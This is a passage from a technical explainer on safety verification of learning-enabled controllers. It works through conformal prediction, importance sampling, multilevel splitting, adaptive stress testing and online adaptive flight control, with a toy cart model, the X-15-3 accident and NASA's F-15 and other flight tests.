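runs, every method that uses independent random runs fails with probability above δ on at least one system that meets the conditions. Here R is the radius of the starting set, r the required accuracy, L the limit on the rate of separation, and T the duration. With r a tenth of R, LT = 1 and δ = 5%, the minimum is about 210 runs for two variables, 7 million for six and 5 × 10¹³ for twelve. In the group's experiments, choosing the starting points cleverly reduced the number of runs, but not the way it grows with dimension.

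Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that turning a probabilistic bound into an absolute one takes exponentially many samples and extra assumptions about the system.

One such assumption is a known limit on the noise. For a linear system, an analyst can then enclose the trajectories of every model that fits the recorded data. Huang and colleagues compared this absolute enclosure with the one from their own method on the system with five variables. The absolute enclosure had 2.6 times the volume of theirs with one kind of noise and 47 million times the volume with another. The second figure corresponds to about 34 times the width in each dimension.

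Probabilistic methods can be defended well against part of the objection. When noise is normally distributed, a limit on probability is the only useful claim. A safety requirement stated as a probability also permits failures that are rare enough. But checking a requirement of one failure in a million still takes about a million runs or more. The defence also fails if the dangerous states do not stay rare, for example if users always start the faulty cart close to its fault.

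### When the controller changes after calibration

If an engineer makes the cart's controller gentler, with u = −0.1x, the cart moves from x = 1 to between 0.8 and 1. Every run therefore leaves the old tube of 0.34 to 0.66 at the first step.

One remedy is a score that the new controller doesn't affect. Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to training data and use it to predict each run from its starting state and the commands the controller issued. The difference between the predicted and recorded runs is the effect of the noise, plus any error in the model. For the cart, the tester would predict the position by adding the recorded commands to the starting position. The deviation from that prediction is the sum of the gusts, which is the same under any controller.

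They calibrated the regions on runs with random commands, then tested them on runs that started at a corner of the starting set and used constant extreme commands. Two kinds of region calibrated directly on the states contained only 66.7% and 11.3% of these runs, instead of the intended 95%. The region calibrated on prediction errors contained nearly all of them, but its volume was about six times as large.

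This region has to allow for every permitted sequence of commands, since a new controller might issue any of them. The test lasted only five steps, or a quarter of a second, and allowed a narrow range of commands. If the cart starts within ±1 and its commands can take any value within ±0.5, the allowance for commands alone widens the region to ±6 after ten steps. The calculation leaves out the controller's steering towards the centre, so the region is too wide to be useful on a track with a limit of 2.

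Model error is a further problem because it can depend on the controller. If it changes no score by more than ρ, widening the region by 2ρ restores the guarantee. One ρ allows for calibration scores that may have been too small, and the other allows for future scores that may be larger. Huang and colleagues leave finding ρ from data to future work, so their theorem does not yet guarantee the high coverage seen in experiments with new controllers.

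### When other agents react

A car that plans around pedestrians faces a circular problem. It needs a region that contains the pedestrian's path, but the path depends on how the car drives, and the car's plan depends on the region. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break the circle by changing the plan in rounds. In each round they record runs under the current plan and calculate a radius q from them. For the next plan they use

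new radius = q + β · (size of the change in the plan),

where β limits how far the other agents' paths can shift for a given change in the car's commands. The first radius must be large enough to be safe without any data.

The size of the change depends in turn on the new radius. If a change of one metre in the radius shifts the other agents by at most κ metres, and q is no larger than the current radius r, the smallest safe new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with six quadcopters, κ was 0.6 and the initial radius was 8 metres. The first round gave q = 1.31 metres, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 metre.

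The team also simulated a car and a pedestrian, and the corrected regions met the 90% coverage target in every round. When the team recalibrated after each round without the correction, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. It also fell almost to zero when the team kept the first calibration throughout. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence because no method led to a collision, which the team attributes to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid collisions.

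The quadcopter study has two technical gaps. The proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, not 0.6. The team also calculates a separate radius for each of the five other quadcopters and uses the largest, but five 90% guarantees ensure only 50% for all five together. Scoring each run by the largest deviation of any quadcopter would close the second gap.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a joint score of this kind for teams of cooperating robots. If four out of five robots must keep their tracking errors within a bound, the mission's score is the fourth-smallest of the five errors. Each mission counts as one calibration run, so the robots' errors do not have to be independent of one another. Changing the safety margins can alter the robots' behaviour, so the method adds a limit on how much the scores can change.

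The limit on the other agents' reactions is the hardest part to justify. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down slightly may step into the road instead of waiting, so a tiny change in the car's plan can shift the pedestrian's path by metres. β would have to be very large to cover such decisions, and the car might then never find a permissible plan.

### How large a change to allow for

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. Robust conformal prediction allows for any change up to a stated size, but the effect on the region depends on how the tester measures that size.

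If no score can grow by more than r, widening the region by r is enough. With r = 0.05, the cart's tube grows from ±0.16 to ±0.21. If instead a small share of runs can change without limit, the tester has to calibrate at a higher level, because no fixed extra width is sure to cover those runs. For example, if up to 3% of runs may change, the tester calibrates at 98% to claim 95%. If that share reaches 5%, no finite region can guarantee 95%.

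Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the necessary widening small. They train a generative model to produce artificial scores for the present conditions, described by an observable quantity such as the average sideways speed of nearby vehicles. They calibrate on these scores and then widen the region to allow for errors in the generative model.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor, under ten changed conditions. When the vehicle planned its whole route once, it collided often with calibration on old data, sometimes with artificial scores but no widening, and almost never with both artificial scores and widening. When it replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even where the regions covered too few runs, so a low collision rate does not prove that a region is valid. Each planning step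 takes less than half a second, which the team calls fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

The guarantee holds only if the true change is no larger than the assumed r. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions with data. A small sample gives an uncertain estimate, and conditions that look similar may still differ in important ways. A tester with plenty of runs from the new conditions could recalibrate instead, so the widening is most needed when there is little evidence for how large it should be.

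## How can simulation estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing?

Checking a failure rate of one in a million on a real machine takes about three million runs without a failure. In a simulator, the tester controls the gusts, sensor errors and other drivers, and can make dangerous conditions common, so a few hundred runs may produce many failures. Because these failures occur far more often than they would in service, the tester has to correct for the added danger before estimating a failure rate.

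### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

The correction requires a *disturbance model* p(x), which gives the probability of each possible sequence of disturbances x. Experts can write it down, or a program can learn it from recorded data. Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* lists what a tester may then look for: any sequence that makes the system fail (*falsification*), the most likely such sequence, or the total probability of failure. A search can find failures easily without measuring how probable they are. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues due from MIT Press in November 2026, also treats falsification and failure probability as separate topics.

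In an early NASA study, *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a research model of a flight controller whose neural networks keep learning during flight. They varied eleven controller settings, each divided into five ranges. Trying every combination would have taken 5¹¹ runs, or about 49 million, but 487 simulated runs covered every combination of ranges for any three settings. Slightly over half of the runs failed, because the controller produced outputs that were not numbers.

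A learning algorithm linked the failures to one gain in the roll controller. When this gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, more than 90% of runs failed, but failures also occurred throughout the rest of its range. The failures disappeared when the team removed the neural networks. A model checker, a program that systematically explores what code can do, then traced the fault to an exponential function in the roll network. The function accepted inputs of any size, and limiting the input fixed the fault.

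The search succeeded, but the figure of "slightly over half" does not estimate the failure rate in flight, because the team chose the settings to cover many combinations regardless of how often each would occur. Thompson and colleagues also warn that testing by simulation depends on heuristics and cannot guarantee safety.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of failure from deliberately dangerous runs. The tester draws disturbances from a second distribution q, which makes failures common, and gives each run a weight:

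w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), summed over all n runs,

where f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. If q makes a disturbance 1,000 times as common as it is in service, a failure that it causes counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every disturbance that leads to failure.

Suppose a system fails whenever a standard normal disturbance exceeds 5. The true probability is 2.9 in 10 million. For a relative error of 10%, plain sampling has to produce about 100 failures, which takes about 350 million draws. If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 5, half of the draws fail, and the weight is

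w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

About 570 draws now give the same relative error. This reduction can make an otherwise impractical test possible. In He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, each simulated run of a taxiing aircraft takes about three minutes. At that speed, 350 million runs would take about 2,000 years, while 570 would take a little over a day.

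The tester doesn't have to place q exactly. Moving its centre from 5 to 4 or 6 raises the number of draws only to about 1,100 or 900, respectively. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* also notes that approximate knowledge of the most likely failures may be enough.

The best possible q contains only failures, in the same proportions as p. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to tests of language models, gives its formula as p(x)/μ for every x that causes a failure and zero elsewhere, where μ is the failure probability. Every draw would then have the weight μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this q requires already knowing μ, so programs approximate it in rounds. In the *cross-entropy method*, a program draws a sample, keeps the draws closest to failure, moves the centre of q to their weighted average,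 and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth each time, the centre in the example moves from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2.

### A failure region that the sampler misses

Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −5. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 in 10 million. The sampler centred on 5 produces such a disturbance only about once in 10²³ draws, so 570 draws still give an estimate of 2.9 in 10 million, with an apparent error of 10%. The error bar does not account for the missed failures, because the tester calculates it from the failures that the sampler found. The estimate is still correct on average in theory, because the one draw in 10²³ would have a weight of about 10¹⁶, but in practice it is half the true value.

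A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the sample around 5 and half around −5, and 570 draws are again enough, but the regions are hard to find. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that cross-entropy estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead adapts a mixture of several distributions, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model that predicts where failures lie, and uses it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability. Each of these methods can still miss a region if none of its draws land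 near it.

A partial safeguard is to draw some of the runs from p itself. If a share α comes from the dangerous distribution and the rest from p, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to derive an upper limit on the failure probability:

limit = estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

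where N is the number of runs, V the variance of the weighted results, and 1 − β the confidence level. This limit is valid even if the sampler misses a region, but the last term makes it expensive. With 570 draws, half of them from p, the limit in the example is 3% at 95% confidence. Plain sampling without a failure would give 0.5%. For a limit of one in a million, the last term alone requires 17 million runs, compared with three million clean plain runs.

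Reducing the number of draws from 350 million to 570 therefore depends on knowing where all the failures are. If a guarantee has to allow for undiscovered failure regions, only the draws from p can be relied on to find them, and they are no faster at this than ordinary testing.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their limit on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They calculated a set of supposedly safe starting states assuming that cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, then reduced the braking to 3. As the number of runs grew, their limit approached the true failure probability faster than the Clopper-Pearson bound. According to the formula, however, with half the draws from p and 95% confidence, even an ideal sampler gives a tighter limit than plain sampling only after enough runs for the plain sample to contain about 90 failures.

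### Multilevel splitting

A failure may need a long series of moderately bad disturbances, and it is then hard to design q for the whole series. *Multilevel splitting* draws every disturbance from p but makes copies of the runs that come closest to failure. Take the cart on the narrow track, unsafe beyond 0.6, with normal gusts of standard deviation 0.1, a start at the centre and ten steps. The method works as follows:

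1. Choose some distances short of the limit, such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.
2. Simulate many runs and record the share that goes beyond 0.3. For each of these, save the position and the number of steps left.
3. Start many new runs from the saved states, with fresh gusts, and record the share that goes beyond 0.4.
4. Do the same for 0.5 and 0.6.
5. Multiply the shares.

For the cart, the shares are about 7%, 6%, 3% and 1.3%, and their product is 1.6 in a million. With 10,000 runs for each level, the relative error would be about 12% if the restarted runs were independent. The true error is somewhat larger, because many restarted runs begin from the same saved states. Plain sampling would need about 44 million runs to reach a 12% error.

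The tester needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, but does not need to know whether the cart will fail on the left or the right. A misleading measure can make splitting worse than plain sampling. For example, the cart with the hidden fault fails in still air only if it starts between 0.731 and 0.732. If the measure is distance from the centre, the program keeps the starts nearest to 1 and −1, tries small variations of them, and discards the starts near 0.73. It then reports a failure probability of zero, although the true value is one in 2,000 and a few thousand plain runs would probably reveal the fault.

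### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second controller that issues disturbances. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial planner for driverless trucks, in a simulated scenario where a car cuts in front of the truck:

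1. At each step, the adversary adds an error to the car's position as the truck perceives it.
2. The planner reacts, and the simulator moves both vehicles forward.
3. The adversary receives the logarithm of the error's probability as a reward, so improbable errors cost it more.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a penalty, which is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed.
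5. The learning algorithm adjusts the adversary, and the next run begins.

In 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the car. Its collision rate is therefore below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, but only for this scenario and this model of the errors. The trained adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. This percentage measures how well the adversary had learned its task, not the truck's collision rate.

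Nearly all the adversary's collisions followed the same pattern, a common weakness called *mode collapse*. So the team also tried diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of errors. It starts with 500 random sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on these, and draws new ones. The finished model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more plausible. Its error sequences had an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. If the sequences were about equally long, a typical one from adaptive stress testing was less likely by a factor with about 600 digits.

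In five of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute these collisions to the planner. They also extracted a few typical error patterns from 300 of the adversary's collisions. These patterns caused collisions again in every scenario they tried, which helps engineers find the cause. The study doesn't estimate the failure probability, which would require weighting the failures as in importance sampling. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) had already proposed using an adversarial agent to guide a sampler that estimates this probability.

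### Dangerous traffic and cheaper simulators

The best-known claim of a large speed-up comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues' 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and useless for this training, so the researchers removed them from the training data. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A factor of that size would reduce the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the result would apply to real roads only if real drivers make dangerous manoeuvres as often as the model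 assumes.

Newer work also tries to concentrate simulator runs where they are most informative. In *ROBOGATE*, a company preprint, Kim (2026) tested robot arms that pick up and place objects. Kim spread the first 20,000 runs evenly over conditions such as friction and the object's weight, then ran a further 10,000 with one of the arms, concentrating on conditions where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. This arm succeeded in 33.3% of the even runs and 63.9% of the concentrated ones. Neither figure predicts its success rate in a factory, where some conditions are much more common than others. The second stage maps the boundary between success and failure more finely, but it would probably give no extra runs to an isolated fault like the cart's, which hardly changes the average success rate around it.

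*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. It first runs a set of driving scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether the car fails. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios and runs each one in the fast simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, or in the slow one otherwise. On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the slow simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer slow runs. The search does not draw scenarios with known probabilities, so the failures it finds cannot be weighted to estimate a failure rate.

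### Errors that more runs cannot remove

More simulated runs reduce the sampling error, but not an error in the disturbance model. If the disturbance in the earlier example really has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, it exceeds 5 nearly ten times as often, which is a far larger error than a sampling error of 10%.

The disturbance model may also treat lasting errors as independent, as in the earlier example of the obstacle detector. Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor noise rather than measuring it. They used normally distributed errors that average zero and grow with distance, and treated them as the worst a specification would allow. They found that a collision requires errors biased to the left. Their model draws a fresh error at each step, so it makes a long series of large errors to the left practically impossible, but a badly aligned sensor could produce such a series every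 day.

The simulated machine can also be wrong. If the real system fails at 4.5 instead of 5, its failure probability is about 12 times the estimate. Flaky simulators add variation, and different simulators can give completely different results. Kim reports that a fine-tuned vision-language-action model completed 97.65% of its tasks in one simulator and none of 68 in another. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the 68 industrial scenarios were also different tasks. Six other learned models scored zero on them too, which might indicate a fault in how the test connects to the models.

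A simulator's predictions of rare failures are difficult to check against reality. Pairing real with simulated runs can correct an average score, but a few hundred real runs will almost never include a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Engineers can check individual parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and braking distances, against recorded data, but they then have to trust the simulator to combine them correctly in extreme conditions.

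If a simulator leaves out the cause of a failure, the estimated probability of that failure is zero, whichever sampler the tester uses. The NASA team could find the fault in the exponential function because their simulation ran the controller's own networks. If they had replaced the networks with an idealised formula, no combination of settings would have triggered the fault.

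## What changes when the controller keeps learning in operation?

Proofs, tests and simulations are evidence about the version of the controller that analysts examined. If the controller learns online, that version may exist only for the first few minutes of service. Nobody has tested the versions that follow, and engineers cannot list them in advance because they depend on what happens to the machine.

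### The learning history becomes part of the state

Suppose the cart starts with its usual gain of 0.5, and a simple learning rule raises the gain g whenever the cart is away from the centre:

x_next = x − g · x + w

g_next = g + 0.1 · x²

The gain is again part of the state. In still air, a new cart that starts at x = 1 moves through 0.5, 0.2 and 0.075. If a new cart instead spends 2,500 steps in a steady push of 0.1, its gain rises to 1.97. It seems to work better than ever, since it stands 0.05 from the centre instead of 0.2. But if someone then moves it to x = 1 in still air, it goes to −0.97, 1.03, −1.20, 1.52 and −2.15, which is off the track. The cart now fails a test it would have passed when new, although nobody has changed its software and nothing in it is random.

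The example supports the earlier point by Wilkinson and colleagues about the learning history. One number sums up that history for the cart, but a network may need thousands. A network's history is also harder to predict, as Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Networks for flight control often have more weights than the aircraft has independent motions, so many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. Unless learning starts from exactly the same values each time, it may not be guaranteed to reach the same result.

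### Limiting what the controller can learn

The simplest remedy is to keep the gain within a fixed range and prove that the cart is safe for every gain in it. Suppose the gain must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The next position is (1 − g)x + w, and 1 − g also lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so

|x_next| ≤ 0.8 · |x| + 0.1.

The cart therefore settles within 0.5 of the centre whatever the learning rule does, even if the rule contains a programming error. This bound is looser than the one for a frozen gain of 0.5, which keeps the cart within 0.2. But with a gain of 2.1, the cart overshoots the centre at every step and lands 10% further away on the other side. Starting from x = 1, it leaves the track at the eighth step.

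The inequality also holds if the gain changes at every step. With several state variables, checking each setting separately is not enough. Take a plant with two variables, a and b. One controller setting gives a_next = 2b and b_next = 0, and another gives a_next = 0 and b_next = 2a. Either setting alone brings both variables to zero within two steps. But if the controller starts at a = 1 and b = 0 and alternates between the settings, beginning with the second, it reaches b = 2, then a = 4, then b = 8, and the values keep growing. The proof has to cover every sequence of settings, for instance by using one measure of distance that shrinks under every setting.

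Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a monitor that resets a parameter to a fixed value, such as the middle of its safe range, if learning moves it outside that range. They warn that the sudden jump may itself be dangerous and needs its own analysis. They add that it may be impossible to find either a safe range or a suitable reset value for controllers that adjust their gains directly.

The cart shows why a range of gains can be hard to choose. If damage reduces the motor to a quarter of its strength, gains from 0.2 to 0.8 act like gains from 0.05 to 0.2. The proof then guarantees only that the cart stays within 2 of the centre, which is the edge of the safe track. A gain of 2.1 would suit the damaged cart, where it acts like 0.525, but it makes an undamaged cart diverge. The worse the damage that learning is meant to handle, the less likely one range is to suit both the damaged and the undamaged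 machine. In the extreme case, damage reverses the effect of a control, and the machine needs a gain of the opposite sign.

Knowing the range of each weight in a neural network reveals little about its commands, so designers can instead limit how much the network contributes to the command. On the cart, any learned correction of up to 0.9 on top of u = −0.5x is harmless. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) applies this idea to an aircraft by combining a learned command of limited size with a conventional feedback law. It uses the size of the learning error, the disturbances and the feedback gain to derive a region that the aircraft cannot leave. The network learns only before flight, but this kind of bound depends on the size of the network's error, not on when the network learned.

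### Proving that learning stays bounded

The alternative is to prove something about the learning rule itself. The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the system's distance from where it should be that never increases. The algebra is simplest if the controller acts continuously instead of in steps. Suppose the track is slightly domed, so that the cart rolls away from the centre at a rate a · x, where a is constant but unknown:

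dx/dt = a · x + u, with u = −g · x and dg/dt = γ · x².

The learning rate γ determines how fast the gain rises. Now choose any number G greater than a and define

V = x² + (g − G)²/γ.

The controller doesn't need to know G, which appears only in the proof. The first term of V changes at the rate 2(a − g)x² and the second at the rate 2(g − G)x². When we add them, g cancels:

dV/dt = −2(G − a) · x².

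This is never positive, so V never exceeds its starting value, and neither x nor g can grow without limit. The cart must also approach the centre, because otherwise V would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

A bounded position is not necessarily a safe one, however. The same algebra gives the exact peak for a cart that starts at 0.5 with a gain of zero on a track with a = 1:

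| Learning rate γ | Greatest distance from the centre | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.1 |

If the controller learns slowly, the cart leaves the track before the gain has risen enough. Fast learning prevents this but leaves a high gain, which can make the loop unstable if the computer issues commands in steps or the motor responds late. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes the same conflict in aircraft. Learning rates that are optimal in theory often cause rapid oscillations, especially when sensors are noisy, and engineers usually need detailed simulations to find a workable compromise. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, *L1 adaptive control* separates learning speed from robustness, so the controller can learn quickly without making the loop fragile.

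The proof also assumes that a is constant. If a sudden change in the plant requires a much higher gain, V jumps, and frequent changes can raise V faster than learning reduces it. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the guarantees of conventional adaptive methods, including L1, typically require unknown quantities to be constant or change slowly. This limits the use of these methods on aircraft whose behaviour changes quickly.

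### How a steady disturbance makes the gain drift

The proof also leaves out gusts. In a steady push of 0.1, the step-by-step cart stays about 0.1/g away from the centre, so each step adds about 0.001/g² to the gain. These additions shrink, but their sum has no limit, and the gain passes 2 after about 2,600 steps. From then on, every small deviation grows from step to step, which makes the gain rise faster. Control engineers call the slow rise *parameter drift*. The drift is hard to notice because the cart moves closer to the centre until shortly before it fails.

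*Projection* stops the drift by moving the gain back to the nearest permitted value whenever learning takes it out of a chosen range. If the range contains G, this also preserves the Lyapunov argument, because moving g back to the edge of the range brings it closer to G and so reduces V.

A *dead zone* stops learning while the error is small enough that ordinary disturbances could have caused it. Suppose the controller learns only when the cart is more than 0.2 from the centre. If the cart starts at the centre with a gain of 0.5, a push of 0.1 never moves it that far, so the gain stays at 0.5. But a steady push of more than 0.4 would still drive the gain past 2. Choosing a dead zone therefore requires a reliable limit on the disturbances, while projection requires a range of safe gains.

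According to Jacklin, a controller that stops learning when the error is low is difficult to verify by analysis. Continuous learning can also cause problems if the controller estimates a model of the aircraft. Jacklin and colleagues explain that the commands hardly change once control is good, so most of the variation in the data is sensor noise. The estimate then tends towards a model in which the controls have no effect. Engineers can add a small probing signal to the commands to keep the data informative, but this makes steady control worse.

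### The X-15 accident

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they had such proofs. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied greatly during a flight. The third aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which was designed to keep its gains as high as possible. It raised them until a small oscillation appeared in the control system and lowered them when the oscillation became too strong.

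On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to a height of about 81 kilometres. An electrical disturbance had affected the controls, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered from the spin at around 36 kilometres but then began to pitch up and down with growing force. The gains should have fallen as the air became denser, but the MH-96 controller kept them high. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Investigators concluded that Adams had also misread an instrument and may have been disoriented, so the controller was not the only cause.

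In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) examined the accident by simulating the aircraft with a model of its MH-96 controller and with a newer adaptive controller designed by a Lyapunov argument. The newer controller stayed stable in simulated conditions where the MH-96 lost control. This supports the case for designing the learning rule around a stability proof, though the researchers knew which kind of failure their controller would have to survive.

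### NASA's learning controller on the F-15

NASA later tested neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the first phase estimated models of the aircraft but did not fully use them in flight. In the second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, a network learned during flight and directly corrected the commands.

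Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe the design, in which a mathematical model of the aircraft, used in reverse, calculates which movements of the control surfaces will produce the motion the pilot wants. If damage makes this model wrong, the aircraft's response differs from the model's prediction, and the network learns a correction that reduces the difference. The team could imitate damage using the aircraft's canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings.

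In simulations of canard failures with the same aircraft and learning rule, the effect of learning depended on the failure. The network clearly reduced the initial upset when the canards moved in the wrong direction, but made essentially no difference when they moved too far in the right direction.

The team also developed a confidence tool to judge the network while it learned. The tool treats the weights as uncertain and calculates an interval around the network's output. In a simulator run, the interval was narrow before a canard failure, widened sharply afterwards, and narrowed again as the pilot's further inputs gave the network more data. Gupta and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a sign of successful learning. The narrowing is useful evidence, but the interval depends on the statistical model used to calculate it, and it can also narrow around a wrong correction.

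In *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2003) worked on stability monitors for the same programme. Such a monitor tracks a Lyapunov-like measure of the learning error and raises an alarm if that measure grows. In the cart's proof, V depends on the unknown a, so a monitor has to use a quantity it can calculate from measurements instead. A monitor can detect divergence only after it has begun, so someone has to decide in advance how the system responds to an alarm, for example by switching to a backup controller.

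The flights gave mixed results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe tests in which the F-15's computer simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces, while the pilot flew in formation. Learning generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions among the problems the programme revealed. In 2009 NASA began a follow-on project to develop simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify.

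### Trying only settings that are probably safe

A learning program can also choose its experiments so that, with high probability, none of them is dangerous. The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt changes the controller's parameters only between runs.

Suppose the program wants to find the best gain for the cart. After each trial, it learns the safety margin f(g), which is 2 minus the greatest distance at which the cart can settle in the worst permitted wind. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that uses the gains tried so far to give an estimate μ(g) and a standard deviation σ(g) for every other gain. The standard deviation is small near the gains already tried and large far from them. The method works as follows:

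1. Start with a gain that is known to be safe.
2. Calculate the cautious estimate μ(g) − β · σ(g) for every gain, where β sets the degree of caution.
3. Treat a gain as safe only if its cautious estimate is above zero.
4. Among the safe gains, try one that may be the best or may extend the safe range.
5. Update the model and repeat.

The theorem behind SafeOpt guarantees that all trials are safe with a stated probability if f is smooth enough. The original version requires a limit L on how steeply f can change and a limit on a more technical measure of its complexity. The program can then treat a gain as safe if its distance from a tested gain is less than the margin at the tested gain divided by L.

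On the cart, a gain of 0.5 leaves a margin of 1.8. If an engineer assumes that the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of gain (L = 1), the program classifies every gain up to 2.3 as safe, including 2.1, at which the cart diverges. The margin is nearly flat around 0.5 but falls steeply as the gain approaches 2, reaching zero at 1.95, where its slope is 40. With L = 40, every trial is safe, but the first extends the safe range by only 0.045, and the program needs 11 steps to reach the best gain, which is 1.

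No finite number of trials can confirm L, the limit on the steepness of f, because f could have a narrow dip between two tested gains, like the cart's hidden fault. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) criticises common implementations for replacing the theorem's β with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. It also considers the technical complexity limit nearly impossible to derive from engineering knowledge, and proposes a version that needs only L and a limit on the measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes justify a limit on steepness from physics, so this version is a more defensible basis for a safety claim.

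Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2016) used a version of SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor without a crash. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) used Gaussian processes to learn how the plant moves, and a Lyapunov function to find the states from which the controller can still recover. Their program explores only within these states and adds more as the model improves. Both approaches assume that the plant stays the same between trials, so a worn motor or a heavier load can make earlier results misleading.

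### Recent flights with online reinforcement learning

Konatala, Milz and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology flew a reinforcement learning controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet (*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, 2024). The controller began each trial without a model of the aircraft. It moved the control surfaces and observed the response for about 20 seconds, then learned to follow pitch or roll commands. After each trial, the team erased everything it had learned. This limited the history that could affect its behaviour to a few minutes, but it also kept the controller from benefiting from earlier flights.

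*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023, of which 7 failed. Three consecutive trials in November 2022 took place at almost the same speed and height. The first and third failed and the second succeeded. In both failures the controller had learned model parameters with the wrong sign, an error that would make the cart's controller push it outwards. The team may have changed settings between trials, so these results don't prove that identical trials can end differently.

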